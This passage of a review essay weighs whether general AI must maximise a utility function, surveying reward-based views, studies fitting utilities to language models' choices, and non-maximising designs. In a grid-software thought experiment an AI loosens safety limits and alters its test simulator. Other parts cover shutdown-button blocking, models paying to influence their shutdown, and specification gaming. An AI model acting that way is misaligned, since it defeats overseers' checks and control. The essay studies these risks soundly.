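In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton argued that predicting the next token isn't a real goal because it doesn't change the world. Without a goal, he said, there is no right or wrong thing to say, so the system has nothing to learn from when it acts. He also adopts McCarthy's definition of intelligence in terms of achieving goals, which makes goals essential by definition and so settles part of the dispute.

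Silver and Sutton's essay "Welcome to the Era of Experience" (2025) makes the more practical argument that human text contains only what people already know. A model trained on the thought of 300 years ago might reason in terms of Newton's physics. To get beyond that, it would have to make predictions, run experiments and learn from the results. Silver and Sutton therefore want agents that learn continuously over months or years, with rewards based on measurable effects in the world. For example, an agent helping someone get fit could get its reward from the user's heart rate, sleep and steps, and the user's feedback could change how much each counts.

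The essay's best example is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system for proving theorems. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated around 100 million more through trial and error. Such methods may soon become more important because the supply of text is limited. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that high-quality text will run out later this decade, and they think data from AI systems' own interactions could replace it.

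But experience and reward are separate requirements. A predictor could learn from the results of new experiments just as it learns from old books, if someone chose the experiments. Sutton's objection about goals also applies less to current frontier systems than to GPT-3, because they have been trained extensively on tasks with right and wrong answers. His objection about learning is harder to answer, because a model whose parameters stay fixed after release can't learn permanently from its own work. This is also why GPT-5 scored zero for storing long-term memories.

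Silver has since left Google DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, a company that is pursuing learning from experience.

### LeCun's world model and cost module

Another objection, from LeCun, is that errors accumulate as a language model writes. If each token has an independent 1% chance of introducing an error the model can't recover from, an answer of 100 tokens avoids such errors 37% of the time, and one of 1,000 tokens almost never does. The arithmetic is right, but the assumptions look wrong for current models, which can notice a mistake and go back. Models have written proofs thousands of lines long, which would be almost impossible at that error rate.

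His alternative, set out in "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" (2022), predicts the consequences of actions in place of words. It chooses an action as follows:

1. A perception module estimates the current state of the world.
2. An actor module proposes a sequence of actions.
3. A world model predicts the states that would follow.
4. A cost module gives those states a number, which is higher the worse they are.
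5. The actor changes the sequence to lower the cost, then carries out the first action or first few actions.

The world model learns by predicting an abstract summary of what will happen, which leaves out details such as the movement of every leaf. The designers fix part of the cost function, which acts like pain or hunger in an animal. The rest comes from a critic that learns to predict future costs.

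Meta built a partial version, V-JEPA 2, in 2025. It learned from more than a million hours of video and then from about 62 hours of robot-arm recordings. To have a robot arm move an object, researchers gave the system a picture of the desired result. The system used its world model to predict the results of possible actions and chose those whose predicted result was closest to the picture. LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 and founded AMI Labs to develop world models further.

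LeCun rejects text prediction as a route to human-level intelligence, but his design still maximises a utility, because minimising a cost is the same as maximising its negative. The design therefore fits the theorists' picture more closely than a language model does. It satisfies reading (c) by construction, although another module can adjust the cost for each task, so the machine need not always maximise the same function.

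### Reward in the leading systems

Wyeth and Hutter note that next-token prediction has become the main pretraining method for frontier systems, while reinforcement learning still plays an important role. These systems did not need reward for much of their general ability, as GPT-3's skills and GPT-4's exam scores show. But the leading systems all rely on reward for some of their strongest results, so they don't show that a system could reach AGI without it.

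Distillation, in which a student model learns to predict text written by a stronger teacher, complicates the question of whether reward is necessary. Yue and colleagues compared a 7-billion-parameter model with a version that had learned from the solutions of DeepSeek's R1, a model trained with rewards. Unlike reinforcement learning, distillation improved the results however many attempts the model was given. The student learned with the ordinary next-token loss, so that stage of its training used no reward.

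An AGI could in principle get its abilities in the same way. Even if its teacher had been trained with a reward, the AGI itself would not have been, so it would be a counterexample to the claim that an AGI must be. It might still copy the teacher's pursuit of goals along with its skills, since the text would contain both.

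## Whether trained models behave as if they had a utility function

Representation theorems show what follows if a system's preferences obey the axioms, but not whether any actual system's preferences do. Researchers can test this in language models by asking a model to choose one outcome from each of thousands of pairs, then checking whether a single utility function fits its choices.

### Fitting a utility to choices

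In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) used 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. In each prompt, they gave the model two descriptions, asked which state of the world it would prefer, and allowed only "A" or "B". They repeated the questions with the options swapped, because a model may favour whichever comes first. For each pair, they calculated how often the model chose each option, such as the parrot 84% of the time.

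To turn frequencies into utilities, they used a Thurstonian model. It treats the utility of an outcome as a random number, drawn afresh for each question from a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The outcome with the higher draw wins, so the probability of choosing X over Y is

P(X over Y) = Φ[(μ_X − μ_Y) / √(σ_X² + σ_Y²)]

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Suppose the fitted numbers for three outcomes are:

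| Outcome | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| C | −0.8 | 0.6 |

A leads B by 1, and √(0.36 + 0.64) is also 1, so the formula predicts that the language model will choose A over B with probability Φ(1), or 84%. It also predicts 84% for B over C. A leads C by 2, and √(0.36 + 0.36) is 0.85, so it predicts A over C 99% of the time.

Researchers can test such numbers by checking whether they predict choices left out of the fitting. If the researchers had left out the choice between A and C, the numbers would predict A with near certainty. A language model that chose C instead would have circular preferences, and the prediction would fail. Random guessing would be right half the time.

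A good fit doesn't show that a model's choices fully satisfy the axioms, because the formula treats contradictory answers as noise. It also can't establish completeness. Mazeika and colleagues take a model's growing decisiveness as a sign of completeness, but the only permitted answers are "A" and "B", and neither indicates a preferential gap of the kind Thornley described.

### Coherence in larger models

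Mazeika and colleagues tested 23 language models and found that larger ones had more consistent preferences. If a model chose between each pair of outcomes at random, a quarter of all sets of three outcomes would form a cycle, in which the model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. In the largest models, fewer than 1% did. Utilities fitted to a model's choices also predicted its other choices better in larger models. The utility of a gamble was also closer to the probability-weighted average utility of its possible results, as expected utility theory requires.

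The researchers also asked open-ended questions, such as which painting the model would save from a fire in a particular museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

These results support reading (a), on which a utility function describes a system's behaviour. They aren't trivial, because the options are particular events and the choices between them could easily have formed cycles. A fit would be trivial for utility functions over whole histories, since any behaviour fits some function of that kind.

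Some of the fitted values are disturbing. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, although the same model may deny any such preference if asked directly. GPT-4o also discounted future money hyperbolically, which can make later choices conflict with earlier plans. If a dollar due in n months is worth 1/(1 + 0.2n) dollars now, $1,150 next month is worth only $958 today, so $1,000 today is better. But $1,150 in 13 months is worth $319 today, while $1,000 in 12 months is worth $294. An agent with these values would plan to wait for the larger sum and change its mind a year later, even though its answers on any one day could fit a utility function perfectly.

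Different large models also had similar utilities, which Mazeika and colleagues tentatively attribute to overlapping pretraining data. If they are right, much of the ranking came from predicting text, and a coherent utility under reading (a) doesn't require a reward under reading (b).

The evidence relevant to reading (c), on which a system represents a utility function internally and acts on it, comes from linear probes, which are simple formulas that researchers fit to a network's internal activity. Here a probe predicted an outcome's utility from the activity its description produced, and in larger models it did nearly as well as the utilities fitted directly to choices. So the network contains information about the ranking, but a probe can't show that the network uses this information to choose, since a network may hold many facts about a sentence that don't affect its answer.

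### Making one option better

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested coherence more severely by changing the options a little at a time. They took outcomes from the earlier study and wrote three worse and three better variations of each, making a ladder of seven levels. An invented example is a park that ranges from a littered lot to a large garden with a lake. They kept 100 ladders after people and another AI model checked them, then compared every level with 30 unrelated outcomes, asking each question 20 times.

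If the unrelated outcome is a new library, a coherent model should choose the park over it at least as often each time the park improves. Across 16 model configurations, an average of only 59.5% of the seven-level curves never fell, with a range of 10.1% to 80.1%. Yet when the models chose directly between two levels of the same ladder, they picked the better one about 97% of the time. A model could therefore choose the modest park over the library, the library over the better park, and the better park over the modest one.

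Larger models didn't reliably pass more often. Without reasoning, the smallest version of GPT-5.4 passed on 25.3% of curves, the middle one on 54.1% and the largest on 41.3%. Letting the models reason before answering raised these figures to 58.2%, 74.3% and 58.6%.

The conflict with Mazeika and colleagues' findings is smaller than it looks. A curve has six steps and fails if it falls at any of them, so an independent 8% chance of a fall at each step would lower the pass rate to about 60%. Neighbouring levels are also much closer in value than most random pairs of outcomes, and under a Thurstonian model mistakes are most likely between outcomes that are close in value. Noise probably doesn't explain everything, though, because Ajayi and colleagues report that the models usually chose the same way nearly every time, so some of the falls were outright reversals.

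A model can also pass the strict test by ignoring improvements, since always choosing the library would produce a flat curve. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest pass rate, but its average curve was nearly flat, and it had the smallest share of curves with a statistically reliable trend. The model with the lowest pass rate, a pretrained model without later training, had a reliable trend in 87.4% of its curves.

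Ajayi and colleagues found that a level's position on the ladder helped predict choices they had held out. Their results are therefore compatible with an approximate utility function under reading (a), one that is right about large differences but often wrong about small ones.

### Preferred outcomes as incentives

People usually work harder for things they want. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether language models do too. They used seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5, and four kinds of outcome. Three involved saving the lives of people of a given religion, people of a given nationality or animals of a given species, and the fourth was political policies.

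Researchers first fitted a separate utility function for each model and kind of outcome. The 28 functions predicted held-out choices with a mean accuracy of 0.944 and a minimum of 0.889. By this standard, the models' preferences were highly coherent.

The models then wrote persuasive essays, grant proposal abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations from Chinese. Each prompt described a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's entry won. For each task, the researchers paired a prompt offering an outcome from the top third of that model's ranking with one offering an outcome from the bottom third. Three AI judges picked the better entry in each of 8,400 pairs. They saw the task and the two entries but not the promised outcomes.

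To check that the tasks and judges could detect a difference in effort, the researchers also varied other parts of the prompt. The table leaves out ties:

| First prompt | Second prompt | First prompt's entry wins | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly ranked outcome | Low-ranked outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Instruction to try hard | No such instruction | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "World-class" writer or translator | "Skilled" writer or translator | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
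| Harmful outcome | No outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

The preferred outcomes made no detectable difference in any of the 28 combinations of model and task, whereas instructions to try hard made a detectable difference in 25. Those instructions also changed the text measurably, for example by adding an average of 66 words to the failure reports, compared with about two for a preferred outcome.

Zhou and Ackerman ruled out several other explanations. The models weren't already doing their best, since a plain instruction improved their work. Larger gaps in utility didn't produce larger differences in quality, and the models did no better even with the prospect of saving 1,000 people than in a competition with no stated outcome. Letting the models reason before they wrote essays didn't help either.

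A small effect remains possible, because the interval reaches 53.6%. The study also left out the most advanced models because of their cost. A more interesting objection is that developers train assistants to do good work for everyone. A surgeon can care who wins an election and still operate equally well on supporters of every party. The models' preferences might likewise affect what they recommend without affecting how well they write.

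Zhou and Ackerman cite some support for this from a 2026 study by Katarina Slama and colleagues, in which models' preferences matched their donation advice and refusals but had mixed or no effects on how well they did tasks. Zhou and Ackerman's own results for harmful outcomes show that a stated consequence can affect writing too. However, they chose causes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid, so the worse entries may reflect a learned reaction to harmful requests and don't show that the models compared the utilities of two outcomes.

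In a related test, *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) fitted preferences to models' answers and used those preferences to predict the models' choices in the last round of games, when no planning is needed. The predictions were most consistently wrong about how much money the model itself received.

A utility function that fits one set of a model's answers may therefore predict little of what the model does elsewhere. Zhou and Ackerman's models satisfy reading (a) when they choose between described outcomes, but the fitted functions failed to predict the quality of the models' work. This is also evidence against the simplest version of reading (c), in which the model uses one internal ranking in everything it does.

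### Prices for flights, flats and hotels

Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, gave models a description of a person's tastes and asked them to estimate in dollars what that person would pay. This matters for software that books trips for users, but it tests a model's estimate of the user's utility, not the model's own utility, if it has one. A model could make inconsistent estimates for someone else and still have consistent preferences of its own.

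The researchers asked for prices in two ways. First, they asked for the most the person would pay for an item. Second, they gave two items with their listed prices and asked how much the price of one would have to change to make them equally attractive. Suppose that, according to the model, a plain hotel room is worth $200 to the person and a room with a view is worth $260. If they cost $150 and $180, the person gains $50 from the plain room and $80 from the room with a view. The answer to the second question should then be that the price of the room with a view would have to rise by $30.

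Ford and colleagues asked each of six models 300 questions, 15 times each, and tested whether any set of values could reproduce the average answers. They let each item have its own value and made no assumption about how features such as room size affect it. For all six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, they rejected the claim that a single utility function could reproduce all the average answers. The remaining error was 1.6–6.1% of listed prices for flights and flats, and 18.9–44.9% for hotels.

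Answers to the two kinds of question differed by more than chance would explain in 41.7% to 87.5% of comparisons, depending on the model. In 2.1% to 12.5% of comparisons, the answers clearly favoured opposite offers, so a program could book a different room depending on which kind of question it used.

The test assumes that an offer's utility is the item's value minus its price, an assumption that can fail for someone on a tight budget. Ford and colleagues also had no human answers for comparison, so their results don't show that language models are less consistent than people, whose stated prices are known to vary with the wording of the question.

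### Measuring goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, offer a way to score how well a goal explains behaviour. In their main example, a mouse sees cheese to its left or right and moves one way. Getting the cheese has a utility of 1 and missing it has a utility of −1. The hypothesis that the mouse pursues cheese, with some degree of reliability β, predicts that it will move towards the cheese with probability

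e^β / (e^β + e^−β)

If β is 0, the mouse moves at random, and as β grows it goes to the cheese more reliably. The score is found as follows:

1. Choose the β that best predicts what the mouse does.
2. Take the average natural logarithm of the probability that this β gives to the mouse's actual moves.
3. Subtract the same average for a prediction that every move is equally likely.

For a mouse that goes to the cheese 80% of the time, the best β is about 0.69, which predicts that 80% rate. The average logarithm of the probability predicted for the mouse's moves is then 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50. Predicting random moves gives ln 0.5 = −0.69, and the mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always reaches the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions. A mouse that always avoids the cheese gets the same score, because its moves can be predicted equally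 well from where the cheese is.

Doubling every utility leaves the score unchanged, as it should, but the score does depend on how hard the goal is to reach by accident. When MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the goal area in a small simulated world, the best policy's score for that goal fell, because reaching it was now weaker evidence that the policy was aiming at anything.

If the researcher doesn't know the system's goal, the method can search for the utility function that gives the highest score. The search must exclude utility functions that depend directly on the system's own actions, because otherwise every system that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the maximum score. Scoring a language model on the text it writes would therefore reveal almost nothing, and researchers would have to score it on something the text affects, such as whether a user's program works.

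The measure makes reading (a) precise and gives it degrees, but it confuses a lack of motivation with a lack of skill. A mouse with a poor sense of smell would score badly however much it wanted cheese. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, correct for this by asking how fully a model uses the abilities it has:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (best result its abilities allow − random result)

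Suppose a model must build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Random towers average 15 cm, and the model is capable of building one 18 cm tall. If it builds one 17.1 cm tall, it scores 0.7.

Everitt and colleagues tested each model separately on each part of the task to estimate how well it could do on the whole. Measurements of the blocks were noisy, so it made sense to repeat them. Models did this when measuring was the whole task, but took fewer measurements when they also had to build a tower. One model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, then measured each one only once. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped only somewhat.

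The tested models date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may be more persistent. The tests also covered only the goal in the prompt. A model might stop measuring because its developers had trained it to be brief. Models ranked similarly across the tasks, which suggests that persistence is partly a general trait.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* examined a model's internal workings as well as its behaviour. The researchers had OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B find its way to a goal square through small grids with walls. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference to its performance, so the model wasn't just relying on a habit such as moving right. In some grids it had to fetch a key to open a door, and it always succeeded.

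When the researchers removed the door, the model still picked up the key in 17% of attempts, and three quarters of its wrong moves took it towards the key. When two equally short paths led to the goal and one had a key on it, the model picked up the key 67.3% of the time. Keys had no value in the task, so the goal in the prompt can't explain why the model moved towards them.

Probes recovered a rough map from the network's activity, with approximate positions for the model and the goal, and plans for several moves ahead. Most of the model's moves made sense given that map, even when the map was wrong. This is better evidence about reading (c) than success scores are, because it links actions to something inside the model. But a map that marks the goal is not a utility function, because a utility function would also have to rank the other places the model could end up.

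### What would show a utility that guides action

The strongest test of whether a model acts on an internal utility would be to alter the activity from which probes recover an outcome's utility and see how the model's behaviour changes. Suppose a model ranks saving pandas above saving tigers, and researchers altered this activity so that tigers ranked higher. If the model used the ranking to act, it should then choose tigers when asked directly, recommend a tiger charity to a donor, and give up more of some other good to save a tiger. Equally large changes to unrelated activity should have no such effect.

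The model's choices should also change when it learns new facts about what they would achieve. If it learned that a donation no longer reached the tigers, it should need no further training to stop recommending that donation, just as a goal-directed rat abandons its old route when the water is moved. The effect should also persist when the prompt gives the model a different character, because otherwise the utility might belong only to the original character.

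Anthropic's experiment on Claude Fable 5 comes closest so far to showing that a trained model has a utility function, because suppressing the model's representation of its grader changed the model's behaviour. Researchers would still have to show that the model ranks different outcomes by a common internal quantity and acts on that ranking.

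## Designs that do not maximise a utility function

Researchers have proposed several designs for artificial general intelligence that do not maximise a utility function. Many of these researchers want to avoid the harm that a very capable maximiser might do if its makers gave it the wrong function.

### A fixed objective and a very capable agent

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) try to make this danger precise in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. They call an objective consequentialist if it scores only outcomes, not the actions that led to them. Rewarding a system for curing cancer is consequentialist, but training it to copy a doctor's actions is not.

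In one thought experiment, an AI maintains the software for an electricity grid. Its reward rises when there are fewer outages and when the software passes simulated tests. Most outages happen because equipment shuts itself down when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit. A very capable AI could therefore cut outages by loosening the limits, and could alter the simulator so that the software still passed. An AI that acted at random would do little damage, because nobody would accept its code.

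The company could ban both tricks, but the AI might find others. The main theorem gives a minimum for how much information about the designer's wishes a reward must contain to keep the results acceptable:

bits ≥ (1/p) · [V · log₂(V/b) + (1 − V) · log₂((1 − V)/(1 − b))]

- V is the lowest acceptable average value, on a scale where the best outcome is worth 1.
- b is the average value, plus half a standard deviation, of what a perfect agent would produce by maximising an arbitrary objective.
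- p is the highest chance a capable agent has of bringing about any one outcome it aims for, averaged over the environments it might face.

The part in square brackets reflects how hard it is to pick out an acceptable outcome. If p is one in a million, the designer has to pick out roughly a million acceptable outcomes, because most will turn out to be impossible.

The proof rests on these assumptions:

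1. The reward depends only on the outcome, and the designer fixes it before the agent learns about its environment.
2. The agent knows its environment and finds the policy with the highest expected reward.
3. The value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. A second version of the theorem allows groups of outcomes with the same value, but one group still reveals nothing about another.
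4. What the agent can bring about is unrelated to what the designer wants.
5. Maximising an arbitrary objective has much worse results than acting with no knowledge of the environment at all.

Marklund and colleagues conclude that a safe reward would need a prohibitive amount of information, but that depends on the numbers. With V at 0.5, b at 0.001 and p at one in a million, the minimum is about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, which is less than many collections of human feedback. They reach a far larger figure by assuming that one outcome takes terabytes to specify. Describing one exact future of the grid's software might take terabytes, but the formula includes only the bits needed to find an acceptable future. The two amounts are similar only if acceptable futures are almost inconceivably rare.

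The third assumption is also doubtful, because people and machines generalise from one case to another. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, makes this objection to a different theorem about AI risk. He argues that an agent that has learned not to steal garden snakes is unlikely to steal an albino one.

The theorem is therefore a warning only about machines that perfectly maximise an unchanging objective. Marklund and colleagues leave open whether it also applies to systems whose parameters stay fixed after release, since these don't explicitly maximise anything, or to systems that keep learning what people want.

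They also prove that a weaker agent can be useful. However little information the designer supplies, some combination of reward and degree of effort gives better results than acting with no information, as long as some uninformed policies are better than others. They weaken the agent by penalising it for moving away from a harmless starting policy, much as developers do when training language models on human feedback.

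### Satisficers and quantilizers

A satisficer accepts any result that is good enough. *Guaranteed satisficing and finite regret* (2018) describes a standard version, which tries actions until it finds one whose average reward is above a set level, then keeps repeating it. If the level is 100 paperclips a day and the machine finds a way to make 120, it stops looking, even if another method would make a million.

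When outcomes are certain, a satisficer maximises a utility function that is 1 for every result that meets the target and 0 for the rest. Under uncertainty, a satisficer and a maximiser of this function behave differently. The maximiser would go on raising its chance of success from 99.9% to 99.99%, perhaps by seizing the factory's power supply, while a satisficer that already expected 120 paperclips would have no reason to.

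But nothing makes a satisficer prefer a harmless method to a harmful one. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), from an institute that studies AI risk, also warns that a satisficer might build a maximiser, since that is a very effective way to meet a target.

*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024) extends the idea to several measures at once. The designer supplies a set of acceptable averages, such as a room temperature between 19 and 21 degrees and a daily cost between $2 and $3. The agent looks for policies whose expected results fall inside the set, then picks among them by other criteria, including safety. It never combines its measures into one number. It can also mix policies. If one policy gives an average of 17 degrees and another 23, tossing a coin between them gives an average of 20, although the room is never at 20.

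Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed quantilizers as a safer relative of the satisficer. A quantilizer needs a utility function, a fraction q, and a base distribution, which gives the probability of each ordinary action, for example how likely a person would be to take it. It then works as follows:

1. Rank the actions by expected utility.
2. Keep the best ones, until their base probabilities add up to q.
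3. Pick one of these at random, in proportion to its base probability.

Suppose one trading plan in 10,000 would make the most money but also cause a crash costing $1 billion. A trader who picked ordinary plans at random would have an expected crash cost of $100,000. A maximiser would choose the disastrous plan every time. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 would choose it one time in 1,000, for an expected cost of $1 million, ten times the trader's. For any cost that is never negative, a quantilizer's expected cost is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution, because no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely.

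But if q were 0.0001, the quantilizer would always choose the disastrous plan. The limit also weakens when the system makes many choices separately. With q = 0.1, six successive choices could make a particular sequence of actions a million times as likely as it was under the original distribution. Choosing a whole plan at once avoids this, but then someone has to supply a safe distribution over whole plans. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilization to picking at random from a heap of apples containing one rotten apple, and raises the question of where a trustworthy distribution would come from.

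In *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, Carey (2019) tested the method on three simulated tasks with misleading rewards. People first supplied examples of how to do each task, and the quantilizers learned to imitate the examples with the highest rewards. In one task, a car had to reach a finishing line on a hill, but its reward depended on how far to the right it was, so a conventional reinforcement learning agent stayed on the right-hand hill. In another, a one-legged robot had to hop forwards but was rewarded for leaning forwards, so the conventional agent leaned and fell over. In the third, a pinball game, the conventional agent trapped the ball between two bumpers to score points for ever.

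Quantilizers did better than the conventional agents on the designer's true measure in all three tasks, but they did not reliably beat plain imitation of all the examples. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 hopped substantially better than the imitator, while the quantilizers did somewhat worse at driving and pinball. Carey also shows that the method's guarantee requires a limit on how far the reward can understate an action's true value. Without such a limit, pure imitation or pure optimisation offers a better guarantee.

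A quantilizer satisfies reading (c), because it contains a utility function and uses it to choose actions. It is also a restricted maximiser, because it has the highest expected utility among all policies that make no action more than 1/q times as likely as it is in the base distribution.

### Agents that don't care how long they run

Thornley's agents, which have gaps in their preferences, come from work on how to switch a machine off. Thornley proved a theorem, which Thorstad sets out, about agents that can leave their shutdown button alone, block it or press it. The theorem assumes, among other things, that the agent plans by predicting its own later choices and cares only about what follows from the button, not about tampering with it. Such an agent will block the button if it prefers the future it expects when the button stays unpressed, and will press the button itself if it prefers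 the other future. An agent with complete preferences can avoid doing either only if it is exactly indifferent between the two futures, and a slight improvement to either one would end its indifference.

*Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) proposes training agents that have preferences only between trajectories of the same length. A trajectory is the agent's history up to its shutdown. Such an agent would work hard for however long it ran, but would not give up anything to run for longer.

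The training method uses a reward function called DReST. The agent plays several rounds of a game without remembering earlier ones, and can affect how long each round lasts. Its reward is based on the share of available coins it collects in a round of that length, and shrinks each time it repeats a length.

In a simplified version with two rounds and two lengths, repeating a length halves the reward for the second round. An agent that collects every coin and always plays the long game gets 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. If it instead picks each length at random, with equal odds, it repeats a length half the time and gets 1 + 0.75 = 1.75 on average. Training therefore favours a random choice of length and full effort at either length.

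In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) used this reward to train game-playing networks and a language model. They measured neutrality, which is highest when the agent chooses every length equally often, and usefulness, the average share of available coins it collects. In games they had not seen before, the networks scored 11% or 18% higher on usefulness than conventionally trained ones, depending on the learning algorithm. The language model reached the maximum for usefulness and nearly the maximum for neutrality.

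A post on the forum LessWrong about the same work, *Towards shutdownable agents*, describes a harder test in which language models could pay to influence when they shut down. After DReST training, four models did this 5 to 20 percentage points less often than conventionally rewarded versions, and 17 to 27 points less often when they had little to gain from it. Training therefore reduced the behaviour in an unfamiliar setting, though this is early evidence from models far from the frontier.

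Thorstad objects that the method makes agents worse at their jobs. Suppose a short game offers 1 coin and a long game offers 100. A conventional agent always plays the long game and gets 100. The neutral agent picks either game with equal probability and gets 50.5 on average, yet both have a perfect usefulness score. Thorstad compares the neutral agent to a man who reasons that he will be richer if he doesn't pay his taxes, whether or not he goes to jail. The man ignores that not paying makes jail more likely, just as the agent ignores that it can lengthen the game.

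Cullen and colleagues accept that their score differs from ordinary usefulness. The loss arises only when the agent has some control over how long it runs, so it might be small for an office assistant and large for a robot that must keep itself working in a remote place.

A neutral agent has a separate ranking of trajectories for each length and no ranking across lengths, so it doesn't maximise one utility function over coins. Raising the long game's prize from 100 coins to 1,000 wouldn't change its choice. But an agent that maximised its share of the available coins could behave the same way, so success in these games doesn't prove that an agent lacks a ranking across lengths. Either way, reading (b) is true of the agent, because it was trained with a reward.

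*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) proposes dropping the continuity axiom as well. A robot designed this way would treat obedience to a shutdown instruction as infinitely more important than its task, and would compare options by their value for the task only when they were equally obedient. It would still maximise an ordered list of quantities, rather than a single number.

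### Active inference

The neuroscientist Karl Friston and his colleagues developed active inference as a theory of how brains work, and other researchers have since built machines based on it. The designer of such a machine supplies a model of how hidden states of the world produce observations, and a preferred distribution C, which gives the probability with which the agent "expects" each observation. An animal's preferred distribution, for example, would give a high probability to feeling warm and fed.

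The agent looks for the policy π with the lowest expected free energy:

G(π) = Σ(o) Q(o | π) · ln[Q(o | π) / C(o)] + Σ(s) Q(s | π) · H(o | s)

Here Q(o | π) and Q(s | π) are the probabilities of observation o and hidden state s if the agent follows policy π. The first sum, called risk, is zero when the predicted observations exactly match the preferred distribution. The second, called ambiguity, uses H(o | s), the uncertainty about what the agent would observe in state s, so the agent avoids situations in which it would learn little from its senses.

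Suppose an agent's preferred distribution gives food a probability of 80%, and it can always see whether it has food, so ambiguity is zero. It has three levers to choose from:

| Lever | Chance of food | G |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 0.22 |
| B | 80% | 0 |
| C | 0% | 1.61 |

The agent pulls lever B. No utility function over the two outcomes, getting food and getting no food, could make lever B the best of the three, because A is best if food has the higher utility and C is best if it has the lower. The agent does minimise a number, but this number depends on the whole distribution of results and is not an average of the values of individual results.

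G also equals the average of −ln C(o), minus the information the agent expects to gain about hidden states. So ln C(o) acts like a utility, and the agent adds a bonus for expected information gain that AIXI does not need.

In "Reward Maximization Through Discrete Active Inference" (2023), Lancelot Da Costa and colleagues worked out when the two approaches agree. They make the preferred probability of each state proportional to e^(βr), where r is the state's reward. As β grows without limit, the preferences concentrate on the states with the highest reward. If the agent above gave food a preferred probability of 99.9%, lever A would have a G of 0.001 and lever B a G of 0.88, so the agent would pull A, as any reward maximiser would.

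Even in this limit, the standard version of active inference is guaranteed to match the best reward-maximising policy only when it plans a single step ahead. A newer version, which accounts for how the agent would respond to each later observation, can match that policy over any finite number of steps. Reward maximisation is therefore a special case of active inference, at least in these models.

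The systems researchers have built are still small. In 2025 a team from the company VERSES AI reported that its AXIOM system could learn simple arcade-style games within 10,000 steps.

### Searching for novelty

Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley went further in "Abandoning Objectives" (2011) by removing the goal from the search. They used an evolutionary method, which randomly changes a population of programs and breeds from selected ones. Such methods usually select the programs that come closest to the goal. Their method, novelty search, instead selects programs that behave differently from earlier ones. It measures novelty as the average distance between a program's behaviour and the most similar behaviours found so far.

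Their best-known test used simulated robots in a maze with dead ends near the exit. Selecting robots that finished close to the exit led the search into the dead ends, and it solved the maze in 3 of 40 attempts. Novelty search selected robots only for finishing in places that earlier robots had not reached. Once many robots had finished in the dead ends, those places were no longer new, so the search moved on and solved the maze in 39 of 40 attempts.

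Novelty search works in a walled maze because robots can end up in only a few different places. When Lehman and Stanley opened the outer wall, robots could be novel by wandering further away, and they rarely found the exit. An open-ended search for general intelligence would face this problem on a much larger scale, because very few of the possible new behaviours would be intelligent. Evolution did produce intelligence without aiming at it, but it took billions of years and selected for survival.

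Recent systems combine a search for novelty with a performance score. Jenny Zhang and colleagues' Darwin Gödel Machine (2025) keeps an archive of programming agents that rewrite their own code. It keeps mediocre agents as well as the best, because a mediocre agent may lead to a better one later. Its success rate on a set of programming problems rose from 20% to 50%, but it chose which agents to modify partly by their performance.

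Novelty search maximises a novelty score at each round, but the same behaviour scores high the first time and low afterwards, so there is no fixed ranking of outcomes. The search computes this score, and a robot it produces can drive through a maze without representing novelty or any other goal.

### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, and colleagues want to avoid agents altogether. Their paper "Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks" (2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that explains the world and answers questions about it, and has no goals in the world. One part generates theories that could explain the data and estimates how probable each is. Another part answers questions by averaging over the theories:

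P(answer | data) = Σ(theories) P(answer | theory) · P(theory | data)

Suppose the evidence from a drug trial leaves two theories possible. One is 60% likely to be true and gives a patient a 1% chance of serious harm. The other is 40% likely and gives a 20% chance. The system should estimate the risk at 8.6% by weighting the theories by their probabilities, while a system that used only the more likely theory would estimate it at 1%. Bengio and colleagues consider this kind of overconfidence a major danger.

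An ordinary language model learns to produce what people would write, including their errors and their attempts to persuade. A Scientist AI should instead treat a sentence as evidence that somebody wrote it, and estimate separately whether it is true. Bengio and colleagues suggest using it for research and as a guardrail for AI agents. Before an agent acted, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action would cause harm, and software would block the action if that probability exceeded a limit set by people.

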